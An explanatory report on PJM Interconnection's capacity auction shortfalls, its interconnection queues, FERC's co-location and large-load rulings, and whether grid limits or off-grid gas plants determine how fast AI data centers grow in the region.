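# PJM's grid limits as a bottleneck on AI computing

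## How PJM supplies power to data centers, and how far short it is

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power market for all or parts of 13 US states and Washington, DC, from the Atlantic coast to northern Illinois. The territory has 67 million people, according to PJM's July announcement of auction results (PJM, 2026). It includes Northern Virginia, a major data center hub, and data centers already account for more than 7% of the region's energy use, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026). In its last two main auctions, PJM bought less generating capacity than its reliability standard requires. It is disputed whether that shortage holds back AI computing or only changes where companies build it and how they power it.

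### What PJM controls and what it does not

PJM directs the flow of power across the grid, plans new transmission lines, studies the power plants that apply to connect, and runs the wholesale markets where plants sell power. It owns no plants, cannot order anyone to build one, and does not sell power to homes, offices or data centers. A data center in Northern Virginia is normally a customer of the local utility, like a household, and the utility recovers its wholesale costs through retail rates that state regulators oversee. State and local authorities grant the permits for most new plants, and in some states regulated utilities decide what to build, with the state commission's approval.

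This division of powers limits what PJM can do about a shortage. PJM (2025) counted more than 46,000 MW of plants that it had approved but developers had not yet built, many of them because of permits, supply chains or costs outside PJM's control. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must also approve PJM's market and connection rules, and in October 2026 it rejected most of a PJM plan for large new electricity users. The plan would have let PJM cut supply to users without matching new generation, which FERC found intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM itself told FERC that its planned one-time purchase of extra capacity will work only if states protect their retail customers from the cost (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

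### Why AI needs steady power

Training builds an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, often for weeks or months on many thousands of chips at once. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

AI training and inference both keep expensive chips busy around the clock. The chips in a training run work in step until the run ends, while inference serves users and automated software at any hour. The largest data centers need a gigawatt (1,000 MW) or more, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. PJM estimates that over 90% of data center load is continuous. It also sees early evidence that AI work can be rescheduled more easily than older kinds of computing, but it wants data center operators to show how flexible that work is.

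Unlike the load from an air conditioner or an office building, a steady load continues at dawn in January, and power plants must be able to serve it then.

### How the capacity auction works

Power plants in PJM sell electricity and, separately, capacity, which is a commitment to be able to supply power when the grid needs it. PJM buys most of its capacity in one main auction, the Base Residual Auction, for each delivery year, which runs from June to May. PJM normally holds this auction three years ahead, but it has been catching up after delays, and it held the July 2026 auction about 23 months before the start of the 2028/2029 delivery year. The figures below are for that auction.

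PJM starts from a forecast of peak demand. The *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) gives a peak of 165,954 MW, 1,375 MW more than the forecast for the year before. Large new users, mostly data centers, account for most of the increase. Many do not exist yet, so PJM is buying capacity for buildings that may open late or not at all. Consumer advocates contest the numbers for that reason.

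The next step turns the forecast into a reliability requirement, the amount of capacity PJM says it needs to keep supply failures to about one day in ten years. PJM's model puts the necessary reserve at 20% above the peak, measured by the full size of the plants. But no plant is certain to deliver its full size in the worst hours, so PJM credits each one with only part of it, its accredited capacity. Averaged over the whole fleet, the credit comes to about 78%. The requirement is then:

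165,953.5 MW × 1.20 × 0.7834 ≈ 156,013 MW

The requirement is lower than the peak it has to cover because the two figures are in different units. Roughly 199,000 MW of actual plant counts as 156,013 MW of accredited capacity.

PJM rates each type of power plant by how much it adds to reliability in the hours when the system is most likely to run short. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* lists a rating of 78% for combined-cycle gas plants, which also make power from their exhaust heat, and 10% for solar panels that track the sun. A gigawatt of gas therefore counts as 780 MW and a gigawatt of solar as 100 MW, so a data center developer would need 7.8 GW of solar to match 1 GW of gas.

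The gap comes from when PJM expects supply shortages. Its forecasts show winter peaks growing faster than summer ones, and winter peaks come around dawn, when solar panels produce little. The solar farm would still generate plenty of electricity over a year, but capacity doesn't measure yearly output. Gas loses its 22 points partly because PJM allows for the risk that many plants fail at the same time. Nuclear plants rate 96%, and batteries that can discharge for four hours rate 59%. The ratings change from year to year. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction* lowers tracking solar to 7% and combined-cycle gas to 75%.

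Owners then offer their accredited capacity at a price. PJM limits the prices at which existing plants can be offered, because competition among suppliers is too weak to keep prices down. It accepts the least-cost combination of offers, up to the point where supply meets a downward-sloping demand curve, so it pays more per megawatt when capacity is scarce. All accepted sellers within an area receive the same price. For the four auctions from 2026/2027 to 2029/2030, PJM has set a floor and a cap on that price, in coordination with the 13 governors and with FERC's approval. In July 2026 the floor was $175 and the cap $325 per megawatt of accredited capacity per day. At the cap, the gas plant in the example above would earn about $93 million a year for its capacity, and the solar farm about $12 million.

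The cap held down the price in July but made almost no difference to the quantity. In an appendix to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), staff reran the auction with the same offers and no cap or floor. The price rose to $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in northern Illinois, and the total value of the capacity rose from $16.4 billion to $29.7 billion. PJM would have obtained only 77 MW more, because owners had almost no other year-round capacity to sell. Because the rerun used the same offers, it doesn't measure how much capacity a higher price would attract over several years, and PJM warns that a cap can reduce investment.

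### Four auctions, from surplus to shortage

Capacity in PJM was cheap until recently. In the 2024/2025 auction, it cost $28.92 per megawatt-day in most of the region, and the reserve was well above target. Owners had retired about 54 GW of plants between 2011 and 2023, but new gas plants had largely replaced them while demand stayed flat. The surplus was gone by 2024, when forecasts began to show a steep rise in data center demand.

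The table's 2025/2026 figures come from PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024), and its 2026/2027 figures come from the *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). The figures for the last two auctions come from PJM's 2026 reports.

| Delivery year | Price ($ per MW-day) | Capacity bought in the auction (MW) | Reserve margin, all of PJM (target) | Shortfall against the requirement (MW) |
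|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | 269.92 | 135,684 | 18.5% (17.8%) | None |
| 2026/2027 | 329.17 (cap) | 134,205 | 18.9% (19.1%) | None |
| 2027/2028 | 333.44 (cap) | 134,478 | 14.9% (20.0%) | 6,517 |
| 2028/2029 | 325.00 (cap) | 138,318 | 14.7% (20.0%) | 6,831 |

The 2025/2026 price applied to most of PJM, but transmission limits raised it to $444.26 in the Dominion zone, which includes Northern Virginia, and to $466.35 around Baltimore. In 2026/2027 PJM ended up 139 MW above its requirement even though its reserve margin was slightly under target; PJM estimates the margin by converting accredited capacity back into plant size. The amounts bought in different years aren't directly comparable, because accreditation changes every year and some utilities have moved in or out of the auction.

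Published accounts put the 2027/2028 shortfall at either 6.5 or 6.6 GW, and both figures come from PJM. Its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) gave 6,623 MW. Two months later, PJM gave 6,517 MW, after subtracting 106.5 MW for customers who had committed to reduce their use when prices rise.

The table alone is not enough to reproduce the shortfall. Some utilities stay out of the auction and cover their own customers with their own plants and contracts, yet the reliability requirement includes those customers. Subtracting only the auction purchases for 2028/2029 would suggest a gap of more than 17,000 MW. With the self-supplying utilities on both sides, the sum is:

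- Bought in the auction: 138,317.8 MW
- Committed by self-supplying utilities: 10,863.8 MW
- Total: 149,181.6 MW
- Reliability requirement: 156,012.9 MW
- Shortfall: 6,831.3 MW

That is 4.4% of the requirement. In terms of plant size, PJM puts the gap at about 8,700 MW.

PJM bought about 3,700 MW more in this auction than in the previous one, but new plants and upgrades to existing ones supplied only 525 MW, about a thirteenth of the shortfall. Most of the rest of the increase came from higher accreditation and from owners offering plants that they had held out the year before. Higher accreditation does little to close the gap because PJM uses the same average credit to calculate its requirement. The requirement rose by 3,613 MW between the two auctions, and only about 1,300 MW of that reflects higher forecast demand.

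### What a shortfall means

A shortfall means that PJM "would have to operate with slimmer reserves and greater level of ..." For 2028/2029 it expects a reserve of 14.7% over peak demand instead of 20%. On most days nobody would notice, but the thinner reserve would matter if several large plants failed during extreme cold or heat. Operators would then call on customers who have sold PJM commitments to cut their use, which totaled about 7,000 MW in the July auction, and on imports from neighboring grids. They would order utilities to disconnect customers in rotation only if these measures fell short. The thinner reserve raises the likelihood of days with such disconnections above the one in ten years that the standard allows.

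The shortfall means that PJM has no headroom, or accredited capacity left for new users after it covers peak demand and the required reserve. This alone does not stop a data center from connecting, but a large one that was not in the forecast and brings no new supply reduces the reserve for everyone else.

The size of the gap in June 2028 is uncertain because it depends on a demand forecast and on the model behind the reserve target. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that utilities have since lowered their demand estimates for large users, and that analysts at Jefferies think PJM's extra purchase could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW. *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rebuilds the reserve model and argues that errors in it cost customers $12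 billion between 2025 and 2027.

PJM's planning points to more strain. PJM (2026) raised its reserve target for 2029/2030 to 20.4% and described that year's case as "tighter", mainly because of a higher peak forecast. The auction for that year is due on December 9, 2026. Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) reported that consumer advocates from five states have asked FERC to postpone it, arguing that households would pay for data centers that companies may never build. PJM's board had already refused them a delay.

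### What a new data center needs

To run a large data center on PJM's grid, a company needs three things, and having one does not guarantee the others.

The region must have enough capacity to serve a data center in the worst hours, and transmission lines must be able to deliver that power. PJM's planning figures for 2028/2029 show that in some emergencies the lines into the Dominion zone and into the area around Baltimore and Washington could not carry all the power those places would need to import.

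The site also needs a physical connection to the grid, through a substation and lines with spare capacity. The studies and contracts that must come first can take years.

Finally, a company can try to avoid part of this by building beside a power plant and drawing power from it directly, which is called co-location. The company needs permission to do so, and the rules are still unsettled.

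## The case that PJM's limits slow the AI buildout

A data center in PJM can connect to the grid in two to three years, while a new power plant takes four to six years or more. Walter Graf, PJM's chief economist, calls this gap "the core of the shortage" in his presentation of the PJM paper *Powering Reliability Through Market Design* (Graf 2026). If power takes longer to arrive than anything else a data center needs, it is the binding constraint, and more chips or money would not speed up AI computing until there was more power.

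PJM's managers say supply cannot keep up with data centers, but the claim that this will hold back AI comes mainly from AI companies and forecasters. The managers worry instead about blackouts and household bills. Utility Dive reported that David Mills, PJM's chief executive, called the situation "not tenable" in a paper. But in *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (Mills, 2026), the board rejected approaches that would limit data centers' growth.

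### The demand forecasts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated in *Build AI in America* (2025) that the US AI industry would need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028. It expected the training run for a single leading model to need 5 GW by then, allowed for several companies training at that scale, and added the power for inference. Anthropic therefore extrapolated from the trend in the size of training runs rather than adding up data centers under construction. It published the estimate to argue for faster permits and grid connections.

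Utilities tell PJM how much data center demand they expect to serve beyond what its ordinary forecast would capture, and PJM adds it to the forecast. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) report in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, written for New Jersey's utility regulator, that the resulting forecast has the summer peak rising from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030, or nearly 7 GW a year. PJM attributes about 30 of the 32 GW of growth between 2024 and 2030 to data centers.

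In June 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, published a model in which US headroom turns negative by 2027. That result, like any headroom figure, depends on how much of the forecast demand appears on time. PJM's auctions similarly left no headroom in its own region for 2027/2028 or 2028/2029.

According to Asianet Newsable's account of the International Energy Agency's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, planned data centers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support, and the agency expects that some will never be built. The agency also lists shortages of memory and chip packaging among the limits on growth, which counts against the view that power alone sets the pace.

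### Why new power plants arrive late

A new power plant has to pass PJM's interconnection studies before it can connect. Engineers work out whether the lines can carry its output, which upgrades are needed and what the developer must pay. PJM used to study projects one at a time in order of arrival. Many were speculative, and when one dropped out, engineers often had to redo the studies for those behind it. A surge of applications in the late 2010s overwhelmed the process. According to *PJM's Speed to Power Problem and How to Fix It*, by the clean energy think tank RMI, the average time from application to operation rose from under two years in 2008 to over eight in 2025. Lahvis and colleagues cite an average of 7.4 years for gas plants just to reach a connection agreement.

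In July 2023 PJM began moving to studying applications in batches, which it calls cycles. Developers must now show control of a site and put down deposits that grow as the studies proceed. Many projects drop out under these rules. RMI counted more than 100 GW of applications for the first transitional batch, of which PJM studied 40 GW and offered draft agreements for 17 GW.

The first full batch is much larger. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) lists 715 projects totaling 201.5 GW, about half of it gas. PJM says that no backlog remains from the old queue and that each project's review should take one to two years. It expects to sign agreements with this group in 2028. Howland's *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project to PJM’s interconnection study* (2026) reports that Oklo, a nuclear company, said missing a batch would delay its 750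 MW project in Virginia by at least 18 months, and that FERC refused to order PJM to take the project back.

Many plants also go unbuilt after they leave the queue, and this is now the larger problem. PJM has signed agreements for about 103 GW of plants since 2020, but only 23 GW had entered service by March 2026, according to Power Magazine. Another 54 GW was not yet in service but needed nothing more from PJM. Much of the remaining 26 GW or so has probably dropped out. By August, PJM put the amount still holding signed agreements at 51 GW and said that many of these projects were delayed or not being built. The problem extends beyond PJM. Across the US, 41% of projects that signed connection agreements between 2000 and 2022 later withdrew, according to Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power*.

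A signed agreement gives a developer the right to connect, but the developer still needs permits, equipment and financing, and the utility must finish any grid upgrades. Lahvis and colleagues report PJM's figures on projects that asked for more time between 2023 and 2025. Local or state permits were the reason in 29% of cases and supply chains in 23%.

Few plants have therefore begun operating. *Construction Metrics*, a PJM presentation (Embert, 2026), shows that developers brought between 3 and 5 GW into service each year from 2022 to 2025, measured by plant size. Only 5 MW of the capacity added in 2024 and 2025 combined was gas. Solar supplied 2,713 MW of the 3,017 MW added in 2025. At the 10% credit PJM gives tracking panels, that solar counts as about 270 MW of accredited capacity. PJM expects the region's peak demand to grow by nearly 7,000 MW a year. Gas additions rose to 940 MW in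 the first months of 2026.

Developers who want to build gas plants now have to wait for turbines. GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi make most of the world's large ones. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that orders stood at 110 GW at the end of 2025, when factories could make only 60 to 70 GW. The manufacturers are expanding cautiously because they have overbuilt before. A combined-cycle plant that once took 40 to 54 months to deliver may now take 60 or more. Transformers are scarce too. In 2025 Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid.

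Costs have risen with the waits. Combined-cycle plants due in 2026 and 2027 cost between $1,116 and $1,427 per kilowatt, but some estimates from early 2026 put new ones at about $3,000. At that price, a 1 GW plant would cost about $3 billion. It could earn $93 million a year for its capacity at July's price cap, or about 3% of its construction cost, so the owner would have to recover most of the cost from electricity sales.

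Graf argues that higher capacity prices in PJM provoke political intervention that weakens their ability to attract builders. Most customers have no long-term contract to protect them when the price jumps, so they pay the increase at once, and politicians press PJM to cap it. Investors expect such intervention and give the high price less weight when they decide whether to build, so the shortage and the political pressure continue. Graf expects the transition to last about a decade. PJM's managers have a reason to favor this account, since it puts much of the blame on forces outside PJM, but Lahvis and colleagues, writing on behalf of a state that has criticized the market, largely agree with it.

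PJM has tried to speed up the plants most likely to be built. In 2025 it added 51 projects, totaling 11.8 GW, to a batch already under study. In June 2026, FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026) approved a separate fast track. PJM can take up to ten projects a year through this track until the end of 2027, and it expects to sign an agreement about ten months after a complete application. Each project must have at least 250 MW of accredited capacity and a commitment from its state to support faster siting. Under the 2028/2029 ratings, a combined-cycle gas plant would need about 320 MW of installed capacity to meet the capacity minimum, while a solar farm would need 2,500 MW.

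Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro told FERC that ten projects a year were too few. Twenty projects of the minimum size would add 5 GW of accredited capacity, less than the shortfall in the July auction, although larger plants would add more. Vistra, a power company that owns existing plants, objected that PJM had not shown how the timing would help in the next few auctions. FERC replied that the plan only had to be reasonable, even if a better one existed. A project that applied in August 2026 would sign in mid-2027, about a year before the 2028/2029 delivery year begins, and most gas plants take far longer than a year to build.

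### Waiting for a grid connection

To connect a data center of several hundred megawatts, the local utility usually has to build a dedicated substation, with transformers to lower the voltage and breakers to isolate faults, and a line to the nearest part of the transmission grid. If that part of the grid is already full, the region also needs new transmission lines, which cross many people's land and require state approval. Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, signs contracts in stages, with the developer first paying for engineering, then authorizing construction, and finally signing the agreement for electric service.

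Bloomberg reported in 2024 that new data centers above 100 MW in Dominion's territory could wait up to seven years for a connection. That was the longest wait, and Graf's two to three years is probably closer to what a developer can expect where the lines have room. The gap matters most for companies that need to be in Northern Virginia, near their existing data centers and the region's dense fiber network.

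PJM cannot refuse to serve a data center on the grounds that the region is short of capacity. Its independent market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM could deny transmission service to large loads it cannot serve reliably. FERC rejected the complaint in March 2026, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026). PJM's board had already decided in January not to create a queue for new loads. As a result, a shortage of power plants does not directly delay a data center the way a shortage of power lines does.

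### Building beside a power plant

An existing nuclear plant has steady output and a strong connection to the grid, so a data center next door might avoid years of waiting for new lines. Regulators limit this arrangement because a plant that serves one customer no longer serves the rest of the region. The data center may also draw backup power from the grid without having paid for it when the plant shuts down for refueling or repairs.

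The first objection is weaker than it looks, at least for the region's total supply. Suppose a data center takes 960 MW from a nuclear plant. At PJM's 96% rating, other customers lose about 920 MW of accredited capacity. If the same data center connected in the ordinary way, PJM's reliability requirement would rise by about 900 MW, because the requirement increases by 0.94 MW for each megawatt of peak demand. The shortage grows by nearly the same amount either way, though co-location changes how soon the data center opens and who pays for the grid.

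Amazon and Talen Energy tested the rules on co-location, or placing data centers beside power plants, at Susquehanna, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that Talen operates. In March 2024 Amazon bought a data center campus next to the plant for $650 million and planned to draw up to 960 MW. PJM asked FERC to approve an amended agreement that raised the load allowed at the site from 300 MW to 480 MW. The utilities American Electric Power and Exelon objected that the data center would use the grid without paying its share, and estimated that other customers could have to pay up to $140 million a year as a result. In November 2024 FERC rejected the amendment two to one. It found that PJM had not shown why this site needed terms different from those in its standard agreement, but it did not ban co-location.

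The companies redesigned the deal in June 2025. Talen agreed to supply up to 1,920 MW through 2042, delivered over the grid by the local utility, PPL Electric. The data center would then pay transmission charges like other customers. The change allowed the project to continue but gave up much of what had made co-location attractive.

FERC turned to the rules themselves in December 2025. In FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings* (2025), it found PJM's co-location rules unjust and unreasonable and told PJM to offer a choice of transmission services:

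- Under **network service**, the standard kind, the grid stands ready to supply the whole data center.
- With **firm contract demand**, the data center reserves a fixed number of megawatts for at least a year. It pays for that amount whether or not it uses it, and faces a penalty if it draws more.
- With **non-firm contract demand**, it draws power only when the lines have room and there is no emergency. It pays no capacity charge, because PJM doesn't plan to serve it in a shortage.
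- **Interim service** lets a data center that wants network service start on non-firm terms while it waits for grid upgrades.

JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* describes the firm option, and JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* describes the non-firm one. A 500 MW data center beside a reactor might reserve 100 MW of firm service. If the reactor stopped, automatic equipment would have to limit the data center's draw from the grid to 100 MW. The company would need to cover the other 400 MW with batteries or backup generators, or reduce demand by idling chips.

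FERC also struck down the rule that let customers subtract unlimited on-site generation from the demand used to set their transmission charges. Large data centers could have used the rule to avoid grid costs and stay partly out of PJM's planning.

In April 2026 FERC rejected the definition of co-located load in PJM's first compliance filing and ordered another filing, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Further Compliance Filing in PJM Co-Location Proceedings* (2026). In June FERC set terms for the new services and asked for more changes. It also reversed part of its own order, deciding that customers with on-site generation should not have to take full network service, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). It accepted PJM's proposal to limit the subtraction of on-site generation above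 a 50 MW threshold, which doesn't count backup generators, according to the National Law Review. Companies now know roughly which services they can buy, but the rules changed repeatedly while they had to choose sites.

### Connecting on condition of being cut first

PJM's other answer to the shortage was "connect and manage," which would let a data center connect without new supply if it agreed to reduce its use when power ran short, before PJM called on customers who are paid to do so. The board adopted the idea in January 2026 for new loads of 50 MW or more. Companies that brought their own new generation would be exempt. The board expected these cuts to be rare and limited to a certain number of hours a year, and suggested that data centers could switch to backup generators. PJM would decide how much demand to cut, but utilities would choose the customers.

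The board made the plan stricter in July. *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (Conboy, 2026) describes a filing that would require utilities to apply the condition, which the board renamed Interim Resource Adequacy Service, to new large loads that lacked enough capacity of their own as of June 1, 2027. Utilities would have to pay data centers for verified cuts, although states could decide which customers funded the payments. PJM would also keep a registry of large loads, partly to improve its forecasts.

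The July plan reversed the board's January decision on the capacity market. In January the board had kept these data centers in the auctions, arguing that they would otherwise avoid capacity costs and leave existing customers to pay them. The July plan leaves additional large loads out of auction demand from 2029/2030 until they bring new supply. Paula Conboy, the board's chair, wrote that existing customers should not pay higher capacity costs because of these loads. Both decisions were meant to protect existing customers, but they rest on different views of how the auction would spread the cost.

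Howland reported that FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026, including the rules for data centers that bring their own capacity. FERC objected on jurisdictional grounds because PJM wanted to require local utilities to apply its service to their retail customers. The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over wholesale markets and transmission but leaves retail sales to the states. FERC also found that the plan might be discriminatory, because two identical data centers could have faced different risks of having their power cut depending on when they connected.

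Breslin (2026), in *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, reported that PJM could go ahead with its registry to track large users, and Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) counted two small pieces of the plan that FERC kept. The decision largely leaves states to decide who loses power first, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). Data centers avoided a condition that many disliked, but they also lost a uniform regional rule, so a company building in Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania may now face three different rules.

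In June 2026, FERC ordered PJM to justify or change how it provides transmission service to large loads. *Show Cause for Large Loads Framework* (Bielak, 2026), a PJM presentation, lists what the order required, including a way to charge large loads for the new transmission they need and a service for those that can be flexible. PJM filed its answer on November 16. It proposed to study large loads and power plants together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026).

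A joint study could help when a data center and a new power plant plan to connect near each other, since engineers could plan the lines for both at once. It would also be faster than the one to two years PJM now allows for studying plants alone. But FERC must approve it first, and a gas plant whose study took a year would still have to wait for its permits and turbine.

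## The case that AI developers can get power another way

A company can open a data center in PJM's territory before PJM's shortage ends. It can build its own power plant, or it can run on grid power for most of the year and cut its use in the few hours when supplies are short. If enough companies can do this, PJM's limits affect how data centers get power and what they pay for it, but do not determine how fast AI computing grows.

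The research group Epoch AI is the best-known source of this argument, although it used to hold nearly the opposite view. In its 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, it expected power to constrain AI before chip manufacturing did. In December 2025, four of its researchers (Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain) published the essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, subtitled "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think" (Epoch AI, *AI energy use*). It appeared in Epoch's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, whose essays give their authors' views rather than Epoch's. But Ostrovsky (2026) came to a similar conclusion in an overview for Epoch, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, answering "Probably" to whether US power production will keep up with data centers.

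### Price and physical supply

Two of the premises are about price:

- Power costs little beside the chips that use it.
- A company that can afford the chips will therefore pay well above the usual price for power that arrives sooner.

The others are about physical supply:

- Builders can add gas turbines, solar panels and batteries quickly once someone pays for them. US power generation has not grown in decades, but demand has not grown either, so the flat record may reflect a lack of customers.
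- The existing grid has unused room for most of the year, which flexible data centers could fill.
- If no single site can get enough power, a company can split a training run among several sites linked by fiber-optic cable. Ostrovsky notes that the largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, while a leading training run could need 10 GW by 2030.

The premises about price can be true even if the premises about supply are false. PJM's rerun of its July auction without a price cap suggests that a higher price in its own market would bring almost no extra power over two years. The argument therefore depends on sources outside that market, such as generators that utilities don't want or hours when the grid has spare power.

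### What power costs beside the chips

Take a data center that draws 1 GW. In July 2026 PJM planned to pay at most $555 per megawatt-day, on average, for new supply in its backstop procurement, the one-time purchase meant to fill the gap left by the auction. If the data center paid that price for 1,000 MW of capacity, the yearly bill would be:

$555 × 1,000 MW × 365 days ≈ $203 million

The alternative is an off-grid power plant, which typically costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). They wrote it for SemiAnalysis, the research firm that forecast that US headroom will run out by 2027.

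Both sums are small compared with the cost of the data center. Tech Jack Solutions, citing Epoch's estimates, puts the cost of the 1.1 GW site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. If the owner writes off that cost over five years, it comes to $6.4 billion a year per gigawatt, and the capacity bill adds about 3% to that. The off-grid plant adds about 16% to the cost of construction.

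The plant's true share is probably lower, because the two figures count power differently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that Epoch counts all the power a site draws, which is more than its computing equipment uses. SemiAnalysis counts only the computing equipment. Some sites also cost more than New Carlisle. OpenAI has committed over $150 billion to Oracle for two off-grid sites with a combined 2.7 GW of computing equipment, or about $56 billion per gigawatt, though the contract covers more than construction.

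The example leaves out the electricity itself. Using a gigawatt around the clock for a year takes 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At an illustrative $50 per megawatt-hour, that costs $438 million, more than twice the capacity bill. The off-grid plant has to buy gas instead. It also needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and maintenance, and matching the grid's reliability would require more of them. The conclusion about price still holds because the capacity and electricity bills together come to about a tenth of the site's yearly cost.

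Delay matters far more, because a finished data center that waits a year for power loses $6.4 billion on the same five-year write-off, which is more than the off-grid plant costs. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of inference can bring in $100 billion a year, enough to pay for the plant in 20 days. That figure seems too high to be typical, since three months earlier Holbrook and Eliahou Ontiveros had written, with two other colleagues, of "tens of billions" per gigawatt. But even at $10 billion a year, six months of revenue would cover the plant.

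### How a data center runs on its own power

On-site power can work with or without the grid. Holbrook and colleagues illustrate the options with a 1,000 MW data center beside a 1,200 MW plant.

A site that uses the grid as backup normally runs on its own plant but has the right to import the full 1,000 MW if the plant fails. This is the most reliable arrangement, but it does little to get a company power sooner, because the site still needs a full-sized connection. PJM would also have to plan for the whole load unless the company accepted a service that PJM could interrupt.

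With limited grid imports, the site might have the right to draw only 250 MW. If the whole plant failed, the company would have to find other power for at least 750 MW of its load or shut that load down. A smaller connection needs less transmission capacity, and the contract demand services that FERC ordered PJM to offer would suit this arrangement.

A fully off-grid site skips PJM's studies, uses none of its headroom and adds nothing to the demand PJM must cover. Many companies treat this as temporary. They start on their own generators and keep them as backup once the utility connects the site, as xAI did at its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis.

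The choice of generator determines whether a company can avoid the turbine shortage that holds up ordinary gas plants. The large turbines that utilities buy produce about 400 MW each, and Holbrook and colleagues report that the earliest delivery slots are now after 2030. Data center developers have turned to smaller machines:

- Aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted jet engines, produce 30 to 115 MW and can change their output within minutes.
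- Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders, like a car engine. They range from 0.5 to 20 MW, so a large site needs dozens or hundreds.
- Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction without burning it. They emit much less nitrogen oxide than turbines or engines, which makes air permits easier to get.

Utilities buy few reciprocating engines, so data centers face less competition for them. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large off-grid data center orders, up from 12 a year earlier. One of them, INNIO, plans to raise its annual output from 3.5 GW in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. This is the best evidence for the supply side of the argument because it shows manufacturers responding to demand. The firm counts 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centers, but it expects these plants to power only about 3 GW of computing equipment by the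 end of 2026. Many of the plants may arrive late.

Small generators waste more fuel than a large combined-cycle plant, and an off-grid site has to keep its own power stable. At Colossus 1, the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second as the chips worked in step. This strained the turbines, and xAI added 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings. Installing turbines quickly can also harm neighbors. Ostrovsky cites xAI's 140 MW data center, which was running after 122 days, as proof of how fast gas turbines can supply power. But he also writes that the turbines in Memphis reportedly lacked pollution controls, and that nitrogen dioxide levels nearby spiked after xAI installed them.

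### Why AI companies accept more outages

Data centers used to aim for 99.999% uptime, or about five minutes of downtime a year. A good grid connection provides 99.9% to 99.99%, and backup generators and batteries cover the rest. Reaching 99.999% off-grid would take so much spare equipment that few projects could afford it.

AI companies have relaxed the uptime standard. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of Meta's self-built AI data centers aim for only 99% uptime, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year, and have no backup generators. Those generators would cost about $1 billion for a 1 GW site. A training run can resume from its last saved state after an outage, and companies can send many inference requests to another site. Losing a few days a year also costs much less than opening a year late.

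However, customers are lowering their standards partly out of necessity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that customers are becoming more lenient because "they have nowhere to go." The lower standards make on-site power affordable, but they are also a sign that the shortage of grid power is real.

### Off-grid sites in Ohio and Texas

Meta is building its Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, inside PJM's territory. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta designed the campus never to connect to PJM's grid. Its first power plant, Socrates South, began operating in August 2026, 17 months after its developer, the gas company Williams, first filed with the state. A new plant in PJM normally takes four to six years or more. Fisher and Abi-Nader (2026), in *Socrates South Shows the Benefits of Consumer-Regulated Electricity*, confirm that the plant has no connection to the public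 grid. They credit a 2025 Ohio law that made it clear an off-grid plant could avoid the connection queue. Both authors campaign for such laws.

Socrates South is small for a campus of this size. Becker (2026), in *Tell the Ohio Power Siting Board*, an appeal from opponents of the plants, says it is a 200 MW plant with 15 turbines and 15 reciprocating engines. The state had also approved plants of 200 MW and 250 MW for the campus, and Meta wanted a fourth of 500 MW. Together they would supply 1,150 MW for a data center of about 1 GW, leaving little spare capacity if several units fail. Ohio regulators have continued to approve such projects, and in November they issued permits for two gas plants that will serve only data center campuses in central Ohio, according to Zuckerman (2026), in *Ohio approves two large power plants exclusively for data centers*.

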